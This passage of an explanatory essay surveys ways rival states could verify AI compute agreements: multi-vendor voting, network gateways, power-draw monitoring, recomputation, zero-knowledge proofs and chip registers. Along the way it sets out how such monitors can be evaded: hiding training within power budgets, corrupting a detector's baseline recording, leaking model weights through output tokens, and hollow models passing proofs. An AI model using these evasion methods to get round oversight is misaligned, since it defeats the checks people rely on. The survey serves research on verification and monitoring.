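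Aarne and Petrie would have designers from rival states justify every choice to one another, which would make a deliberate weakness harder to pass off as an ordinary engineering decision. They expect that very suspicious states might accept only a new, jointly developed design. They would also publish the procedures for overseeing production, because the attackers they worry about most are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway.

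With Nvidia's mostly closed firmware, a foreign government has little besides the company's word that the chips contain no kill switch.

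## Can an agreement be checked if no chip is fully trusted?

B can't prove that a chip from A has no hidden function, and nobody has shown that an enclosure can keep a determined state out. But B can still catch A cheating by comparing several imperfect sources of evidence. To get B to accept a false statement, A would have to corrupt all of them in matching ways.

### Three processors and a vote

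Suppose that three rival makers each supply a processor that counts the same computation. A has a 10% chance of having compromised each one, independently of the others, and the compromised processors all give the same false count. If B accepts any count on which two processors agree, the chance of a false result is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If B requires all three processors to agree, the chance falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%. But any one maker can then halt the system by having its processor disagree, and the chance that at least one processor is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. This would be a serious problem if the chips stop working without an approved count. If the processors only report, a disagreement only starts an investigation, so requiring unanimity is more practical for B.

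These figures hold only if the three processors are independent, which is hard to achieve. Rival makers may use the same commercial design software, buy the same ready-made blocks, or send their layouts to the same foundry. The flaw in Infineon's library spread to many products through this kind of sharing. The table shows the effect of adding a 2% chance that something the makers share has compromised all three processors. In the last row, A controls one of the makers, which B should probably assume if that maker is in A.

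| Situation | False result, majority vote | False result, unanimity | At least one processor compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| three independent makers | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| the same, plus a 2% chance of a shared flaw | 4.7% | 2.1% | 29% |
| A controls one maker, the others are independent | 19% | 1% | 100% |

The shared flaw makes a unanimous false result 21 times more likely. Adding more makers that use the same foundry would hardly help, because the 2% risk from the shared flaw would remain. Baker and colleagues suggest running computations on devices from different suppliers, which can expose back doors unless they all activate together.

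### The six-layer and Oxford schemes

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a whole agreement. They described six "largely independent" layers of verification:

1. security features in the AI chips themselves
2. taps on the network links between chips
3. sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

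In their view, any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built. If each layer had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers together would have an 88% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.7⁶). But one success by A could defeat several layers. For example, the taps and sensors both need secure computers to analyse their data, and neither can detect anything in a building that B doesn't know about.

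Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They warn that the three technical layers of verification will "likely be circumventable" until research makes substantial progress. The other three layers could start sooner, but it is unclear how reliable they would be.

Harack and colleagues were more specific about timing in a University of Oxford report the same month. They proposed combining simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where computers can check sensitive data without revealing it. They judged that rules on computation in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, and perhaps "within a few years". They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data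 centres and that militaries would use the chips for secret work. They were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons.

The devices that collect evidence can be much simpler than the AI chips they monitor. Buyers of AI chips pay for speed, and Baker and colleagues report that it often takes priority over security. A power meter can be slow, so its makers can use a small, older-generation processor and publish a design short enough for both sides to read. Inspectors can photograph such a processor in days instead of years. If they find a flaw, A and B can replace the device without scrapping the AI chip. However, A and B might need millions of devices, because precise monitoring could take one per AI chip. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

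### Watching the cables

Taps could go between individual AI chips, between servers, or where a data centre connects to the outside world. Baker and colleagues consider tapping the links between chips very difficult, because those links are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less of the communication. In both cases, B would have to work out from a sample of the traffic whether the chips ran only the declared program, which is an unsolved problem.

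Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, chose the outer connection. All traffic would pass through a gateway, which overwrites any parts of a message's address label that could hide information and releases messages on a fixed schedule so their timing can't carry a signal. A processor supplied by B hashes the contents and sends B only the hashes. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random, and A has to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If A has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it.

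In this design, the two sides never have to trust the same processor. B trusts its own hashing processor, and A can check that processor with an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that diverts some of the light in a fibre. The splitter gives A a copy of everything sent to B, so A can confirm that only correct hashes leave. A's own device controls when the hashes leave, and B checks it with another splitter. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs.

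Both sides still have to be sure there is no other way for data to leave the building, such as a hidden cable or radio. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and gates as highly feasible in under two years, though mainly as a way to prevent chip theft.

A could also hide information in the AI's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could escape even if the output is checked. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 AI chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway makes it harder to take the results of hidden work out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop A from running that work inside.

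So far the gateway exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second that a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Measuring the electricity

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a meter on the power supply should limit how much work A can hide. But B doesn't know how much energy each operation took. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending largely on the numbers involved. An 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

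A can therefore run its declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the saving on hidden work, while B has to allow for the possibility that the declared work was expensive. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, measured against the same capacity, can't exceed the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

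The 0.26 covers uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The 2 is there because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A can hide the most when h is 0.42, where both limits equal about 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out that A hid more operations than the chip could perform if it did only 16-bit work. If the declared work keeps the chip fully busy, the time limit is zero and A can't hide any operations.

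The 1.16 is a pessimistic upper bound, partly because the cheapest hidden operations multiplied zeros, which trains nothing. A schedule built to match the declared energy hid at least 0.41. B can tighten the limit with other rules, such as recomputing the declared work to find out how much energy it should have used. At an A100's top speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the figures mean this for a data centre with 10,000 chips:

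| What B can check | Hidden work as a share of capacity | Time to hide 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| power only, upper bound | 1.16 | 32 days |
| power only, matched-energy schedule | at least 0.41 | 90 days or less |
| power with the strictest extra rules, upper bound | 0.059 | 21 months |

With 100,000 chips, even the last figure would be only two months. A power meter is therefore weak evidence on its own but useful when combined with recomputation. The measurements also came from the chip's own energy counter, which B could not trust in practice.

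B can learn more from the pattern of the current than from the total. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

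Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and did worse against some disguises they had not seen. In one study that Kimpson cites, detection fell to 43%. Kimpson's own test used one chip and a small model, and nobody tried to adapt the disguises to his detector.

B would have to trust the sensor, its recorder, and the original recording of permitted work. The recording is the easiest to corrupt, because B has to make it on A's chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. An ordinary test would not have exposed the problem, because the detector still caught undisguised training and raised no extra false alarms. A may also object to the sensor, because attackers can use detailed power measurements to extract keys. The two sides could keep the recordings on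 site and release only the alarms.

### Recomputing part of the work

A developer normally saves a model many times during training. B could pick two consecutive saved versions at random and have a computer repeat the training between them using A's code and data. If the result doesn't match the later version, A's account is false.

This would take place in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. B supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the answer. A controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and lets out only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". A's secrets are safe even if B has rigged its computers to steal them, as long as nothing else gets out of the room. Harack and colleagues' jointly verified data centre has the same purpose.

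Random checks easily find widespread cheating but can miss a single false step. Suppose A joins the records of two different training runs at one point among 10,000 segments. If B recomputes 300 segments, it has only a 3% chance of picking the false one. Baker and colleagues therefore want every segment to undergo tests that need little compute, such as a check for sudden jumps in the model's weights. A could also hide finished weights in the training data and write code that loads them, so B has to examine the code as well.

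Honest results may differ too, because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software. If B has to accept small differences, A can hide information or extra work in them.

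Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that this allowance is mostly unnecessary when people use a finished model. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the chip model, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few pieces of software that added numbers in an order that varied by chance. A would need to record little more than the batch size during use, because the other conditions rarely change.

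Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the exact results of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor. B could use it to check some of A's results without trusting any AI chip, and could run it on an older processor that both sides had audited. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that such emulation would be around 10,000 times slower, so one second of a chip's work would take nearly three hours. Cankaya tested the software on running finished models, not on training them.

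### Proofs that need no trusted AI chip

A zero-knowledge proof would let B check a computation without repeating it or seeing A's model. First, A publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, which it can't change later. It then turns the computation into a long list of equations and proves that all of them hold. A common technique reduces a claim about the sum of 2³⁰ (about a billion) numbers to 30 short rounds. In each round A has to answer a random challenge, and a false claim almost certainly leads to a wrong answer. B has to trust the mathematics and its own computer, which can be an ordinary one.

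The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys existing systems, and *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) presents a faster one. Another system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proves that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor chose.

| System | What A proves | Time on one AI chip | Does it hide the model? |
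|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens | about 13 minutes | yes |
| Sable | a 32-billion-parameter model processed 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | no |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | a 400-billion-parameter model processed 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds, in batches | yes |
| VeriLoRA | one step of fine-tuning a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes | yes |
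| zkLLMPoT | a 13-billion-parameter model reaches a stated score | about 2 minutes | yes |

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent governance studies judged zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for the largest models. That judgement is becoming outdated for running trained models. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, so proving a random 0.1% of requests would add only 4 to 5% to the work. B could check a proof in 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. But A would have to use a version of its model that calculates only with whole numbers, which is slightly less accurate.

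For training, VeriLoRA still has an overhead of about 1,000 times, and it proves only fine-tuning, where most of the weights stay fixed. If a full training run of a million steps had the same overhead, proving 300 random steps would add 30% to the run's computation. zkLLMPoT needs much less computation because the amount doesn't depend on the length of training, but for the same reason it can't show how much computation A used.

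A valid proof may also show less than it seems to. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed proofs of this kind with little computation. No proof can show what else A's chips were doing. Cankaya's draft system therefore relies on network taps and recomputation, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup in case they mature.

### Chips that nobody declared

Everything so far applies to data centres that B knows about. To find hidden ones, Baker and colleagues would trace AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and check the location and owner of a random sample. If A has 4 million registered chips and has moved 5,000 of them to a secret site, the rule of thumb for sampling implies that B would need to ask to see about 2,400 chips for a 95% chance of choosing a missing one. Checking the chips doesn't require destroying them, so this is a modest effort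 for a state.

But the register has to be complete. Countries already own large numbers of chips whose history nobody has traced, and a foundry under A's control could make chips that never enter the register. B would need inspectors at the foundries and a way to account for older hardware. Chips that cannot run without permission would be useless at a secret site, but they would raise all the objections to foreign control.

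B could also look for the data centre itself. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, and suppliers of specialised equipment have records of their customers. A could build underground or underwater, or divide the chips among many small sites. Each option makes the site harder to see but probably involves more people, such as the staff of the few companies that know how to build data centres underwater.

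Those people are a source of evidence that doesn't depend on any chip. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, B would have an 87% chance of hearing about it that year. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and frighten them all at once. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme going for years even though the programme was large. AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

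Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that A can't easily identify a staff member who talks. They also propose rewarding whistleblowers and protecting their identities. Interviews might expose inconsistencies between people's stories, even if none of them means to reveal anything.

Intelligence agencies can work without A's cooperation by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Other countries may be unable to check what B's agencies report, and B may not want to reveal how it got the information. B could instead use the information to decide which building to ask inspectors to visit, and they might find evidence there that everyone can examine.
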